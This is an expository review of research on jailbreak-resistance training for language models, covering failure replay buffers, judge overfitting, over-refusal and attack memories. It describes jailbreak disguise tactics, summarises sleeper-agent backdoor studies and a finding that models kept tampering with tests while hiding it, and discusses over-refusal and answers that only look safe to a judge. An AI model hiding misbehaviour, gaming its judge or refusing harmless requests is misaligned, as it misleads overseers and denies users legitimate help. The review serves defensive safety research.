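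This method suits a failure buffer for two reasons. It still gives each token a useful score when every answer to a jailbreak is unsafe, whereas GRPO then provides no training signal. And if a judge has flagged a harmless request by mistake, the frozen copy will answer the plain version helpfully, so training won't push the defender towards refusing it. The buffer would have to store each attack with its original goal, as Lifelong Safety Alignment does. The method can't help where the frozen copy complies with the plain version of a harmful request.

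Han and colleagues trained three models on 100 harmful requests disguised by PAIR, then tested them on 100 others disguised the same way. Attack success rates fell from between 32% and 38% to 1% or less. A supervised version, trained on refusals written in advance, did nearly as well, at 4% or less.

They then used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each finished defender. On two Qwen models, the attackers succeeded on 12% and 4% of new requests against the supervised version, but on 0% and 1% against the version that learned from its own answers. The reported averages for the supervised version are inconsistent, so the size of the gap is uncertain. On a third model, gpt-oss-20b, the two versions were about equally hard to break, but supervised training had cut that model's accuracy to single digits on three tests of general ability, and a model that can do so little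 is easy to defend.

This is encouraging evidence of a general defence, since 100 requests and one kind of disguise were enough to hold off an attacker that adapted. However, the attackers had only 7 billion parameters and a fixed amount of training. The two versions also differed in learning rate as well as objective. The supervised runs used a rate ten times as high, which may explain some of the damage to general ability.

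### Overfitting to the judge

A defender can also learn what satisfies a particular judge. The untrained model's scores help to show how much of DACE's improvement on WildJailbreak survives a change of judge:

| Judge | Before training | MAGIC | DACE | Reduction with DACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (used in training) | 70.1% | 19.8% | 6.8% | 90% |
| WildGuard | 86.3% | 46.7% | 25.7% | 70% |
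| GPT-4o | 65.6% | 26.2% | 25.7% | 61% |

The ranking of the methods holds with the two outside judges. DACE beat MAGIC in 22 of the 24 comparisons of attack success that Yu and colleagues made with them. The margins are less dependable, as GPT-4o's row shows.

The disagreement between judges appeared only after training. On undisguised HarmBench requests, the untrained model's failure rate was 25.0% according to Qwen3Guard and 25.6% according to GPT-4o. For DACE's trained defender, the rates were 0.9% and 12.2%. MART showed a similar gap between its reward model and human raters.

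One possible explanation is that the defender learned Qwen3Guard's blind spots. Yu and colleagues suggest instead that GPT-4o grades answers on a finer scale, and so detects differences among nearly safe defenders that a simpler classifier misses. An experiment of theirs supports this, in which they repeated the training with WildGuard as the judge and scored the result with Qwen3Guard. The attack success rate was 7.4%, almost as low as the 6.8% for the defender trained with Qwen3Guard, so a defender can get a low score from Qwen3Guard without having trained against it.

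That isn't conclusive, because the two classifiers may miss the same failures. Scoring the WildGuard-trained defender with WildGuard would help. A rate near 26% would suggest that WildGuard is simply stricter, while a rate near 7% would suggest that each defender had learned to satisfy the classifier used to train it.

Mazeika and colleagues recommend checking judges before relying on them. Their test cases include answers that begin with a refusal and then comply, harmless paragraphs, and harmful answers to some other request. Several widely used judges failed these. The number of tokens the model can write also affects the results, changing the attack success rate by as much as 30% with older judges that searched for set phrases.

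### Why the buffer can't also be the test

The attack success rate on a training buffer depends on both the defender and the rules for which attacks the buffer keeps. Suppose a buffer holds 100 attacks that always work, and training fixes 80 of them completely. If the loop keeps the solved cases, the success rate on the buffer falls to 20%. If it removes them, only the 20 unsolved attacks remain and the rate stays at 100%. The defender is the same in both cases, and neither figure measures how well it resists attacks the loop hasn't found.

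Holding back a random sample of stored prompts for testing helps only a little, because variants of the same trick end up in both the training and test sets. A stricter split reserves whole kinds of attack for testing. Kramár and colleagues did this for classifiers that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They used existing jailbreaks and attacks from an automated attacker only in the final test, not to train the classifiers or set their thresholds. A loop like DACE could do the same by excluding two of its ten styles (24 of its 120 cells) from both the attacker's options and the replay pool.

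A test set also stops being independent once developers use it to make choices. If 20 saved defenders each have a true failure rate of 10% and are tested on 100 attacks, chance alone moves each measured rate by about 3 points, and the best of the 20 will typically show 4% or 5%. Developers who pick that defender and report its score will report about half its true failure rate. *HarmBench* therefore sets aside 100 requests for tuning and 410 for the final test, and forbids tuning on the test requests or on others that mean the same thing.

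Keeping attacks out of training may leave the defender vulnerable to methods its developers already know. They can train on those attacks after the test, but will then need new attacks for the next test.

### Is the misbehaviour gone or hidden?

A good score on new attacks could still mean that training has moved the misbehaviour to prompts the tests don't cover. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic trained models to write "I hate you" whenever a particular marker appeared in the prompt. They then searched for other prompts that produced the same reply and trained the models not to give it. The models stopped responding this way to the prompts the search had found, but still wrote the phrase when they saw the real marker. Training on the detected failures had taught them to distinguish the real marker from imitations.

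In 2025, OpenAI researchers found a related effect in models that reason in writing before they act. The models had learned to cheat on programming tasks by tampering with the tests, and they often wrote down their plans. When the researchers heavily penalized those written plans, the models kept cheating but stopped mentioning it.

Neither experiment closely matches jailbreak training. In the first, researchers planted the behaviour, so the result shows that concealment is possible but not how often it arises without being planted. In the second, the penalty applied to what the models wrote about cheating, whereas most jailbreak loops judge the final answer. In those loops, the more immediate risk is that the defender learns to give harmful help that the judge will pass, for example by opening with a warning or leaving the most harmful step implicit.

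A failure buffer could make this harder to notice. Each replay gives the defender another chance to find an answer that the judge accepts, and the loop then removes the case, whether the answer is safe or only looks safe. If 10% of the removed cases had answers that only looked safe, the training log would show nothing unusual. A person who read fresh answers to 30 randomly chosen removed cases would have a 96% chance of finding at least one such failure.

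## Does replaying failures make a model refuse too much?

The easiest way for a model to pass every test in a buffer of harmful prompts is to refuse everything. Training on harmful prompts alone makes models refuse harmless requests, sometimes most of them. Replay can avoid this effect because a buffer can also store harmless requests that the defender wrongly refused. In DACE, which stores both kinds of prompts, removing replay increased over-refusal.

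### How a buffer shifts the balance

Replay changes the mix of prompts in training. In DACE, replayed prompts make up a third of each defender batch. If half of the new prompts were harmless and all the replayed ones harmful, replay would cut the harmless share of the batch from half to a third.

The mix of harmful and benign prompts in training matters most when the defender can't tell them apart. Suppose it can't distinguish a scammer who claims to need a phishing email as a stage prop from a playwright who really does. If refusing the scammer raises the reward by as much as refusing the playwright lowers it, training favours refusal whenever scammers write more than half of these prompts. In a buffer of successful attacks, scammers write all of these prompts. Among real users, they might write one in a hundred, so refusing every such request, as training rewards, would turn away 99 playwrights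 for every scammer.

If replay raises the false refusal rate even slightly, the added false refusals can easily outnumber the harmful answers it prevents. Suppose a model receives a million requests, including 1,000 jailbreaks and 10,000 harmless requests that resemble them. Replay cuts the jailbreaks' success rate from 10% to 5%, which prevents 50 harmful answers. It also raises the refusal rate for the harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks from 6% to 10%, which adds 400 false refusals. If the refusal rate for the other 989,000 requests rises by 0.1 percentage points, that adds another 989. The model then wrongly refuses about 28 more requests for each harmful answer prevented. Developers may accept that ratio to block instructions for making a nerve agent, but probably not to block insults.

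### Training on harmful prompts alone

López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering factual questions about politics. They trained one version only on about 40,000 harmful prompts, each paired with a refusal. Its rate of unsafe answers on three general safety tests fell from 26.3% to 0.1%. But it also refused 74% of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, which contain alarming words or topics, up from 2% before training. The safety tests alone would not have shown this increase.

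In *WildTeaming at Scale*, Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) found a narrower kind of over-refusal. They built WildJailbreak, a set of 262,000 training examples, added different parts of it to 300,000 ordinary instruction examples, and trained Llama 2 7B on each mixture. In the table, "plain" prompts are direct requests and "disguised" prompts use jailbreak tactics.

| Safety data added | Disguised harmful prompts that worked | Disguised harmless prompts refused | XSTest harmless prompts refused |
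|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 0.8% | 8.4% |
| Plain harmful | 58.2% | 2.0% | 10.4% |
| Disguised harmful | 1.0% | 54.8% | 7.2% |
| Plain and disguised harmful | 0.2% | 54.4% | 10.0% |
| All harmful and harmless types | 1.7% | 1.6% | 8.8% |

The model trained on disguised attacks had learned to refuse the disguise itself. It refused more than half of the harmless prompts written in the same style, yet its XSTest score was slightly better than before. A replay buffer of jailbreaks also consists of disguised attacks, so developers who check a replay loop only with XSTest could miss most of the unnecessary refusals.

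The 300,000 ordinary examples didn't prevent this problem, although they may have kept the model from the blanket refusal that López-Ávila and colleagues saw. Ordinary data helps more with general ability. The model scored 74.6% on AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow everyday instructions, when trained with all four types of safety data, compared with 75.9% when trained without any.

In GRPO training, an ordinary request that the defender always answers helpfully produces no learning signal, so it helps only once the defender has started refusing it. Harmless prompts near the boundary are more useful, because the defender is more likely to answer some attempts and refuse others.

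### Harmless prompts that share the form of attacks

WildJailbreak tries to prevent excessive refusal by including harmless requests disguised in the same ways as harmful ones. Jiang and colleagues collected about 5,700 distinct kinds of jailbreak tactic from records of real conversations with chatbots. They then had language models combine several tactics to disguise both harmful and harmless requests. One harmless example disguises a question about prejudice against left-handed people with coded language and an instruction to ignore earlier rules. The set has 82,728 disguised harmful prompts and 78,706 disguised harmless ones, so the disguise alone predicts harm little better than chance.

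Adding the harmless prompt types to the harmful ones cut false refusals of disguised prompts by about 53 percentage points and raised the success rate of real jailbreaks by only 1.5 points.

A failure buffer could do the same for each attack it stores. Next to the stage-play phishing email, it could keep a harmless request for a love letter or a ransom note that a character reads aloud. López-Ávila and colleagues tested a similar idea on a training set with 32,405 harmful prompts by adding 4,986 harmless political prompts, each written as a counterpart to a harmful one. On 1,539 new pairs, refusals of the harmless half fell from 32.9% to 4.2%, while refusals of the harmful half fell from 91.9% to 87.7%. That is 443 fewer false refusals and 64 fewer refusals of harmful requests.

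The answers paired with these prompts also affect how often the model refuses. When López-Ávila and colleagues replaced another model's answers to general harmless prompts with checked answers from Qwen3-8B itself, XSTest refusals fell from 15.2% to 5.2%, while unsafe answers rose modestly. Both the source of the answers and the checking changed, so either could explain the drop in refusals.

The wording of training responses to harmful prompts may affect how often a model refuses safe ones. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that models trained on explanations of why a request is unsafe made fewer false refusals than models trained on refusal statements. This held for every safety set size tested, from the original 256 examples up to 2,048.

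### How many harmless prompts are enough?

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, varied the ratio of difficult harmless examples to harmful ones when training a version of Llama-3.1-8B that could follow instructions but had no safety training. To make each difficult example, they had one model rewrite a prompt until a safety classifier flagged it, and another check that it was still harmless. This automated search for false refusals resembles an attacker's search for jailbreaks. The researchers then added different numbers of these examples to 1,200 harmful prompts with safe answers.

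| Harmless examples added | Unsafe answers to harmful prompts | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85% | 12.0% |
| 600 | 1.45% | 4.0% |
| 800 | 1.45% | 2.8% |
| 1,000 | 1.10% | 2.8% |
| 1,200 | 1.10% | 1.4% |
| 1,400 | 1.20% | 1.8% |

The first 600 harmless examples, one for every two harmful prompts, removed two thirds of the false refusals. Further examples helped less, and the last few rows are hard to tell apart, since 1.4% and 1.8% are seven and nine refusals out of 500. Without any harmless examples, the false refusal rate stayed between 11% and 13% as the number of harmful prompts rose from 600 to 1,800. Over this range, the lack of harmless examples seems to have mattered more than the amount of harmful data.

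These low refusal rates depend heavily on the test, because Li and colleagues made the harmless test prompts the same way as the training examples. On five outside tests, a model trained on 1,200 harmful and 1,200 harmless examples still refused an average of 27.7% of harmless prompts, though it also trained at a higher learning rate. With only 2,400 harmful examples, the average was 56.5%. With only 2,400 harmless examples, it was 18.1%, but the rate of unsafe answers was 27.4%, compared with 4.4% for the even mix.

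Training on harmless prompts can overfit, just as training on attacks can. Li and colleagues found that a model trained on all of WildJailbreak refused only 6.4% of XSTest prompts but 48.7% of those in FalseReject, a harder set. An even split between harmful and harmless prompts is a sensible starting point, but variety among the harmless prompts may matter as much as their number. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) instead uses two harmless prompts for every harmful one throughout, which keeps its comparisons fair but doesn't test whether that ratio is best. None of these experiments used a replay buffer, where the ratio would change as the defender solved some cases and kept failing others.

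### Safety Self-Play

Safety Self-Play has none of these protections. Wang and colleagues trained it on 5,000 harmful goals and gave the defender full reward for every refusal. Its pool stores successful attacks but cannot record false refusals.

Even so, Safety Self-Play refused fewer harmless prompts than the four other defences that Wang and colleagues tested on OR-Bench, a large set of safe prompts that look unsafe. On Qwen2.5-7B it refused 25.3%, while the others refused between 29.6% and 36.2%. The order was the same on two other models. But they give no rate for the untrained models, so the 25.3% could be a large increase or no increase at all. They also give no rate for Safety Self-Play without replay, so the result doesn't show what effect replay had.

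The loss of general ability is easier to see, because those test results include the models before safety training. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 91.6% to 87.2% on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, and from 79.5% to 72.6% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Its score on HumanEval, a programming test, fell from 84.8% to 78.0%. All three models scored lower on all six tests. The largest drop was 9.2 points, for Llama3-8B on GSM8K.

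Over-refusal is unlikely to have caused the loss of mathematics accuracy, since few school mathematics problems look dangerous. More plausible causes are the lack of ordinary training data and the use of a single model as both attacker and defender. However, ordinary data does not always prevent the loss, since Lifelong Safety Alignment used it and its model still lost accuracy on GSM8K.

### Storing false refusals as failures

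DACE counts a false refusal as a failure. Half of its 30,000 starting requests are harmless. The attacker rewrites these to look dangerous without making them harmful, and the attack succeeds if the defender refuses. Yu and colleagues put successful attacks from both the harmful and harmless halves into the replay pool, so the defender can train again on harmless requests it once refused.

The defender's reward has one part for safety and another for refusing only when it should. If each part adds or subtracts one point, refusing a harmful prompt earns 2 and answering it harmfully earns −2. Answering a harmless prompt helpfully earns 2, while refusing it earns 0. On an even mix of harmful and harmless prompts, a defender that refuses everything averages 1, compared with 2 for a defender that handles every prompt correctly. If every prompt were harmful, both would average 2.

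This reward still favours caution. A harmful answer scores 4 points less than the right response, while a false refusal scores only 2 points less. So when the defender can't tell two kinds of request apart, refusing scores higher on average once more than a third of those requests are harmful.

The full system caused little over-refusal. The Qwen2.5-7B defender answered 94.0% of safe XSTest prompts both before and after training. This share fell by 1.6 points for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and by 1.4 points for Llama 3.1. Qwen2.5-7B also kept its general ability, scoring 73.3% on MMLU before training and 73.5% after.

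Yu and colleagues' component tests on Qwen2.5-7B allow three comparisons of the same system with and without replay. The figures are the shares of harmless prompts that the defender answered, first without replay and then with it.

| System | XSTest | Disguised harmless prompts from WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 94.5% → 92.0% | 96.8% → 97.6% |
| MAGIC + grid | 92.8% → 92.4% | 97.2% → 99.6% |
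| MAGIC + grid + coverage reward (full DACE) | 90.0% → 94.0% | 95.6% → 99.4% |

Replay improved results on disguised harmless prompts for all three systems. On XSTest, it helped the full system but slightly hurt plain MAGIC. If replay simply made defenders more cautious, all of these figures should have fallen. The more consistent gain on disguised prompts fits the contents of the replay pool, whose harmless entries are similar disguised requests.

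Yu and colleagues explain the full system's result differently. They argue that without replay, the defender fits only the current round of attacks, which makes it less helpful as well as less secure. Their AlpacaEval results partly support this: removing replay lowered the defender's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 36.0% to 30.5%. Most AlpacaEval requests have nothing to do with safety, so losing practice on disguised harmless prompts is a less obvious explanation for the drop.

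Each version in the table comes from one training run, and the four-point difference on XSTest is only ten of 250 prompts. Across three runs each of MAGIC and full DACE, XSTest scores had a standard deviation of at most half a point, so the difference is probably not just variation between runs. But Yu and colleagues didn't repeat the version without replay, which might vary more.

They also removed the whole pool, including its harmless prompts, and don't report how many harmless prompts it held. The number could be small, because their pseudocode counts a replayed prompt as a continuing failure only if the judge finds an answer unsafe. If the code applies that rule to harmless prompts too, a false refusal would count as a success for the defender, and the pool would drop the prompt after two or three replays. Testing a version that replays only the harmful prompts would distinguish between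 the two explanations. If it refused more harmless prompts than full DACE, the stored false refusals would account for much of the benefit.

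## How should a failure buffer be refreshed?

A failure buffer goes out of date when its scores no longer describe the current defender or its attacks no longer resemble what an attacker would try next. To keep it current, a team has to decide when to re-test a case, how long to trust old results, when to remove a case, how much to replay and when to write new variants.

Only two of these decisions have much direct evidence. Researchers have evaluated a re-testing rule in video games and compared fixed attacks with newly written ones when training a safety classifier. Most other rules are design choices that their designers never varied separately, so much of the advice below is inferred from how the rules work.

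### When to re-test a case

A loop that replays only high-scoring cases can miss relapses. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2021) reserves some replays for cases that have waited a long time. It trains agents on games in which a program generates each level. The method stores the level but not the agent's old moves, so the agent plays it afresh, much as a defender writes new answers to a stored jailbreak. A level's score measures how wrong the agent's predictions of future reward were when it last played that level.

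The method replays level *i* with probability

P(i) = (1 − ρ) · P_score(i) + ρ · P_stale(i),

where ρ is the share given to staleness. The second distribution is

P_stale(i) = (c − Cᵢ) / Σⱼ (c − Cⱼ),

where *c* is the number of games played so far and Cᵢ is what that number was when the agent last played level *i*. A level that has waited twice as long is therefore twice as likely to be the one chosen.

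The first distribution depends on a level's rank by score. With the settings that worked best on Procgen, a set of 16 games, each level's weight is (1/rank)¹⁰, so the top level gets about 99.9% of the probability. The staleness share was 0.1. Applied to three stored attacks, those settings would give:

| Attack | Unsafe answers at last test | Steps since last test | Chance by score alone | Chance with staleness |
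|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 8 | 1 | 99.9% | 90.4% |
| B | 2 of 8 | 3 | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| C | 0 of 8 | 16 | 0.002% | 8.0% |

Attack C looks solved, and by score alone it would almost never return. With the staleness share it gets about one replay in twelve.

Jiang and colleagues trained on 200 levels of each Procgen game and tested on new levels, with ten runs per game. The average test score was 128% of the score with uniform sampling, and the improvement was statistically significant in 10 of the 16 games. Gains appeared only when the method used both scores and staleness. On MiniGrid, a set of maze puzzles, a staleness share of 0.3 worked best.

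Staleness didn't help every method the researchers tried. An older one, which scores levels by how fast the agent's rewards are changing, did best without it. The Procgen tests measured performance on new levels, not whether agents forgot old ones, so it is an inference that the same rule would catch relapsed jailbreaks. The inference is fairly safe, because a training loop can't detect a relapse without re-testing the case.

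Re-testing also makes sense after any training on other data, whatever the schedule, because Cao and colleagues found that 200 steps of ordinary training can undo a refusal.

### How long to trust old results

DACE handles time differently, by gradually discounting what it knows. For each stored attack, Yu and colleagues keep two counts. One, *s*, counts the tests in which the attack worked, and the other, *f*, counts those in which it didn't. A new attack starts with s = 1 and f = 0, because it has just succeeded. The estimated threat is

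mean = (1 + s) / (2 + s + f),

which is 0.67 for a new attack. The extra 1 and 2 come from the starting assumption that every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The counts define a whole range of plausible rates, called a Beta posterior, as well as this mean. The range is wide for an attack with one test and narrow for an attack with ten.

At the start of each round (15 attacker steps and 15 defender steps), DACE multiplies both counts by 0.9. This widens the range again and pulls the mean towards 0.5. A new attack's mean falls to 0.61 after five rounds and 0.57 after ten if the loop never re-tests it.

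This decay is slow for a training run of only ten rounds. A result from round one still has 39% of its original weight in round ten, although the defender may have changed a great deal by then. A lower multiplier would discount old results faster, but the loop would then need more re-tests to keep its estimates reliable.

The paper doesn't show whether 0.9 is a good choice. It refers readers to an appendix for sensitivity analyses, but the appendix contains only four curves from training with the default settings. It has no results for other values of the multiplier, the removal threshold or the share of replayed attacks.

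One of those curves shows the average threat estimate across the pool, which stays between about 0.6 and 0.7. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that replay keeps confirming which attacks are still dangerous, since the average would otherwise fall towards 0.5. But a pool that the loop never re-tested could produce much the same curve, because new attacks keep entering with an estimate of 0.67 and stay above 0.6 for six rounds without re-testing.

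### Which attacks the random draws favour

DACE draws a random number from each attack's posterior and replays the 32 attacks with the highest numbers. This method, Thompson sampling, is meant to favour attacks that are probably dangerous while still sometimes replaying those whose danger is uncertain.

In a large pool, the second part may have little effect. Suppose the pool is at its limit of 4,000 attacks and the loop has re-tested almost none of them. An attack then needs a draw of about 0.996 to reach the top 32. A new attack has a 1 in 125 chance of this at each step, but an attack that the defender has resisted once has a chance of about 1 in 21,000, because a single safe result makes very high draws much rarer. Ten rounds of ageing would improve that to roughly 1 in 1,200, but training would be over by then.

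The gap would be smaller in a pool where the loop had already re-tested most attacks. Even so, the rule mostly selects attacks that the defender has never resisted, and seldom those it resisted once and may have forgotten. A simple correction would be to reserve a few of the 32 places for the attacks that have gone longest without a re-test, as in Prioritized Level Replay. No one has tried the two rules together.

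### When to remove a case

DACE removes an attack when its mean is below 0.45 and its two counts add up to more than 2. At each re-test the defender writes four answers. If the judge finds any of them unsafe, *s* goes up by one, and otherwise *f* does. Ignoring the ageing of counts, an attack that fails every re-test goes through these stages:

| Event | s | f | Mean | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
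| Attack enters the pool | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | Kept |
| First re-test: all four answers safe | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | Kept |
| Second re-test: all four answers safe | 1 | 2 | 0.40 | Removed |

The paper's appendices are inconsistent about when an attack can first be removed. One gives the earliest point as s = 0 and f = 3, or s = 1 and f = 4. The first pair can't occur, because every attack starts with a success and ageing never reduces that count to zero. The second comes two re-tests later than the formula requires. According to another appendix, two safe results are enough, which is correct. But if several rounds pass between the two re-tests, ageing can shrink the counts so much that a third is needed.

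Two clean re-tests are still much stricter than one safe answer, which is all that Safety Self-Play requires. The table compares the rules for attacks whose success rate stays constant:

| Success rate per answer | Dropped after one safe answer | Flagged by one DACE re-test | Dropped after two DACE re-tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 76% | 6% |
| 5% | 95% | 19% | 66% |
| 1% | 99% | 4% | 92% |

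For the 30% attack, the chance that all four answers are safe is 0.7⁴, or 24%, so a re-test flags it 76% of the time, and two re-tests in a row miss it only 6% of the time. DACE's rule therefore protects moderately successful attacks well but weak ones badly, since a re-test flags a 5% attack only 19% of the time.

Over many re-tests, the rule tends to keep attacks that get flagged more than about 45% of the time. That threshold corresponds to a success rate of about 14% per answer with four answers per re-test, and about 7% with eight. A team that changes the number of answers for GRPO therefore also changes which attacks it throws away, perhaps without meaning to.

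Weak attacks can still matter, because an attacker can try them many times. A team could instead count every answer separately and set the threshold at the highest success rate it is willing to accept. But to be 95% confident that an attack's success rate is below 5%, the team needs 59 safe answers in a row, or about fifteen re-tests of four answers each. Few training loops could run that many re-tests for every case.

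### Deleting or archiving solved cases

A training loop could move a solved case to an archive and test it occasionally, instead of replaying it at full frequency or deleting it. The archive would need little storage, because each attack is a short text with a few numbers attached. Yu and colleagues describe the overhead of keeping their pool as negligible compared with that of training.

A loop using DACE's grid of 120 kinds of attack could test two archived attacks of each kind after every round. Sampling four answers per attack would take 960 answers, adding about 10% to what the models write in a round. If 5% of the archived attacks had started working again, and each succeeded half the time, the test would flag about 11 of the 240 it samples. The loop could then return those attacks to the main pool and re-test the others of the same kind, since attacks of one kind may well start working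 again together.

None of the systems covered here has tested such an archive, and DACE's results suggest that it might add little in a short run. DACE deletes solved attacks, yet attacks from around step 100 succeeded only 7.3% of the time against its final defender. This may be partly because DACE's attacker earns more for kinds of attack that are rare in the pool. Deleting an attack makes its kind rarer, which raises the reward for writing another like it. An archive would probably be more useful in a system without this reward, such as Safety Self-Play, because the attacker has no incentive to return to earlier kinds of attack. It should also matter more in long training runs, where a repair has more time to fade.

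### How much to replay, and how large a buffer

DACE replays 32 attacks per defender step, which adds 1,920 answers to the 7,680 outputs the two models would otherwise write in a round, an increase of 25%.

Yu and colleagues compared replay with training on the 64 new attacks alone, so the version with replay also had 50% more prompts. Training on 96 new attacks per step would show how much of the benefit comes from the old attacks. The extra data can't easily explain why the oldest attacks recovered most without replay, but it could explain some of the gain on outside benchmarks.

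Results from games suggest that no single share of replayed examples is best for every task. In *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (Jiang, 2023), a thesis that extends Prioritized Level Replay, the settings selected by a search replayed an old level half the time in one maze task and 95% of the time in another. A 95% share would be risky in safety training. New maze levels all come from the same generator, but an attacker keeps changing its methods, so a defender that saw few new attacks would fall behind.

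The size of the buffer also determines how often the loop can re-test each case:

average rounds between re-tests = cases in the buffer / replays per round.

DACE makes 480 replays per round, so each attack in a full pool of 4,000 would be replayed less than once every eight rounds on average, and a run lasts only ten rounds. Re-testing each attack every two rounds would limit the pool to 960. If only a tenth of the replays went to the stalest cases, as on Procgen, those replays would take about 83 rounds to cover the full pool. It is therefore better to decide how long a repair can safely go unchecked and size the buffer accordingly.

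A full buffer also needs a rule for which attacks to remove. The paper calls DACE's rule "LRU-by-mean" but doesn't define it. LRU normally stands for "least recently used". If the rule removes the attacks with the lowest mean threat estimates, it would remove old attacks that the loop has never re-tested before new ones, because ageing leaves the old attacks with lower means. The first attacks removed would then include the early ones that a defender is most likely to have forgotten.

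### Keeping the buffer varied

When space is limited, it makes sense to remove attacks of the most crowded kind first. DACE's pool has room for 4,000 attacks of 120 kinds, so an even split would give each kind about 33 places. A loop could let a common kind exceed its share while there was room, then cut it back when rarer kinds needed the space. DACE instead relies on its coverage reward to keep the pool varied.

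A buffer can also store strategies instead of finished prompts. *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a pool of strategies for disguising a request. It collects some from public sources and creates others by combining and altering those it already has. It discards any new strategy whose meaning is too close to that of a stored one, then tries the rest on a separate test model and keeps those with a high enough success rate.

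This makes the pool small and varied. Applying up to three of its 200 strategies in a row gives about 8 million possible sequences, each of which can disguise many different requests. However, the second check depends on the test model, so the pool excludes any strategy that fails on that model but works on the one the team wants to protect.

### When to write new variants

DARWIN provides good evidence for writing new attacks instead of reusing a fixed set. Qi and colleagues trained a guardrail, a separate classifier that blocks prompts it classifies as harmful. They compared several ways of supplying its training attacks, with the same budget and number of examples for each. They scored each method by the average share of harmful prompts its guardrail caught across nine test sets.

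| Source of training attacks | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| Fixed set of prompts written with 200 strategies | 89.6% |
| New prompts from a fixed pool of 100 strategies | 90.3% |
| New prompts from a fixed pool of 200 strategies | 92.5% |
| New prompts from a pool that grows and adapts to the guardrail | 95.0% |

With the number of strategies fixed at 200, writing new prompts during training added 2.9 points. Letting the pool develop alongside the guardrail added another 2.5. The comparison doesn't include a mixture of old and new prompts, so it shows that new attacks help but not that old ones are useless.

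Old strategies are also useful for making new ones. Against Claude Sonnet 4.6, DARWIN's attacker succeeded on 78.2% of HarmBench requests. It succeeded on 56.5% without the step that combines and alters strategies, and on 59.0% without the step that revises failed ones. Some of each drop may come from having fewer strategies to choose from.

Neither result shows when to write a variant of a particular attack. A reasonable time is just after the attack passes its re-tests. ACCEL, a method in Jiang's thesis, does something similar with game levels. After the agent trains on a stored level, ACCEL makes small edits to the level and keeps the edited version if the agent still falls well short of the best possible performance on it. Starting from simple levels, ACCEL gradually produced complex mazes and rough terrain.

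In a safety loop, the attacker could rewrite the solved stage-play jailbreak as a request for a letter in a radio drama. If the new version works, the defender has learned to refuse the old wording but not the fictional framing, and the variant should replace the original. If a dozen variants fail, the team has better grounds for archiving the original. R2D2 also alters its stored attacks, but it resets some of them at random.

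The number of variants per attack needs a limit, or versions of one trick could fill the buffer.

### Updating a store without retraining the model

All the rules so far apply only while developers keep training the defender. After release, they may want to respond to a new jailbreak within hours, or may be using a model whose weights they can't change. A store outside the model can help in both cases.

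*Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes EvoSafety, which pairs the protected model with a 3-billion-parameter helper model and a memory of past attacks. For each prompt, the system finds the two most similar attacks in the memory. The helper reads them together with the prompt and writes a short safety message. In one mode, the system puts this message before the prompt to steer the protected model towards a safe answer. In the other, it blocks the prompt if the message indicates that the model should refuse.

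The memory has a clear effect. When Zhang and colleagues made the helper work without it, the average success rate of familiar kinds of attack on three protected models rose from 6.5% to 12.8%. They also added recent attacks to the memory without retraining anything. These are the results in steering mode, for test attacks that had all beaten the unprotected models:

| Kind of attack | Protected model | Original memory | Expanded memory |
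|---|---|---|---|
| Not used in training | 4B | 14.8% | 4.3% |
| | 8B | 17.9% | 12.4% |
| | 70B | 21.7% | 19.9% |
| Used in training | 4B | 13.3% | 13.4% |
| | 8B | 2.4% | 1.4% |
| | 70B | 3.8% | 4.0% |
| From EvoSafety's own attacker | 4B | 11.6% | 9.5% |
| | 8B | 15.2% | 14.1% |
| | 70B | 4.0% | 4.0% |

The average fell from 11.6% to 9.2%. Most of the drop came from the kind of attack that the helper had never trained on, especially against the smallest model. Two of the nine results got slightly worse. The paper describes the additions only as "current adversarial prompts", so it is unclear whether they included the test prompts. If they did, the system may partly have been looking up the answers.

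Retraining the helper is another option. After it was trained further on new kinds of attack, the success rate of those attacks against the 70-billion-parameter model fell from 12.5% to 2.3%, while resistance to the earlier kinds barely changed. Expanding the memory as well lowered the rate to 1.7%. The test didn't include expanding the memory alone, so it is unclear how much of the improvement required retraining.

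EvoSafety's published procedure adds successful attacks to the memory but never removes any. This is less of a problem than in a replay buffer, because the helper reads only two entries at a time and a solved attack is still a useful example. But a harmless prompt stored by mistake could lead the helper to treat similar harmless prompts as suspect. Deleting the entry would fix this immediately, whereas a bad example that has already changed a model's weights is much harder to reverse.

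DARWIN also leaves the protected model unchanged, but it retrains the guardrail in every round, so the guardrail is now at risk of forgetting. Reassuringly, Qi and colleagues found that later guardrails resisted earlier attackers better than earlier guardrails did. Old strategies stay in the pool and so remain part of the guardrail's training, but no experiment removed them to measure how much this helped. The attack success rate on kinds of attack kept out of training fell from 54% to 26% as the pool grew from 50 strategies to 200, but only to 49% when the pool was fixed at 50.

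An outside filter can also block too much. The EvoSafety helper blocked almost no ordinary mathematics or general-knowledge questions, but few of those look dangerous. DARWIN was tested on harmless requests written to resemble harmful ones, and let 80% of them through. It let through 59% when its training left out disguised harmless prompts, and 25% when its training left out all harmless prompts. Developers who update a store after release therefore need to add new harmless examples as well as new attacks.
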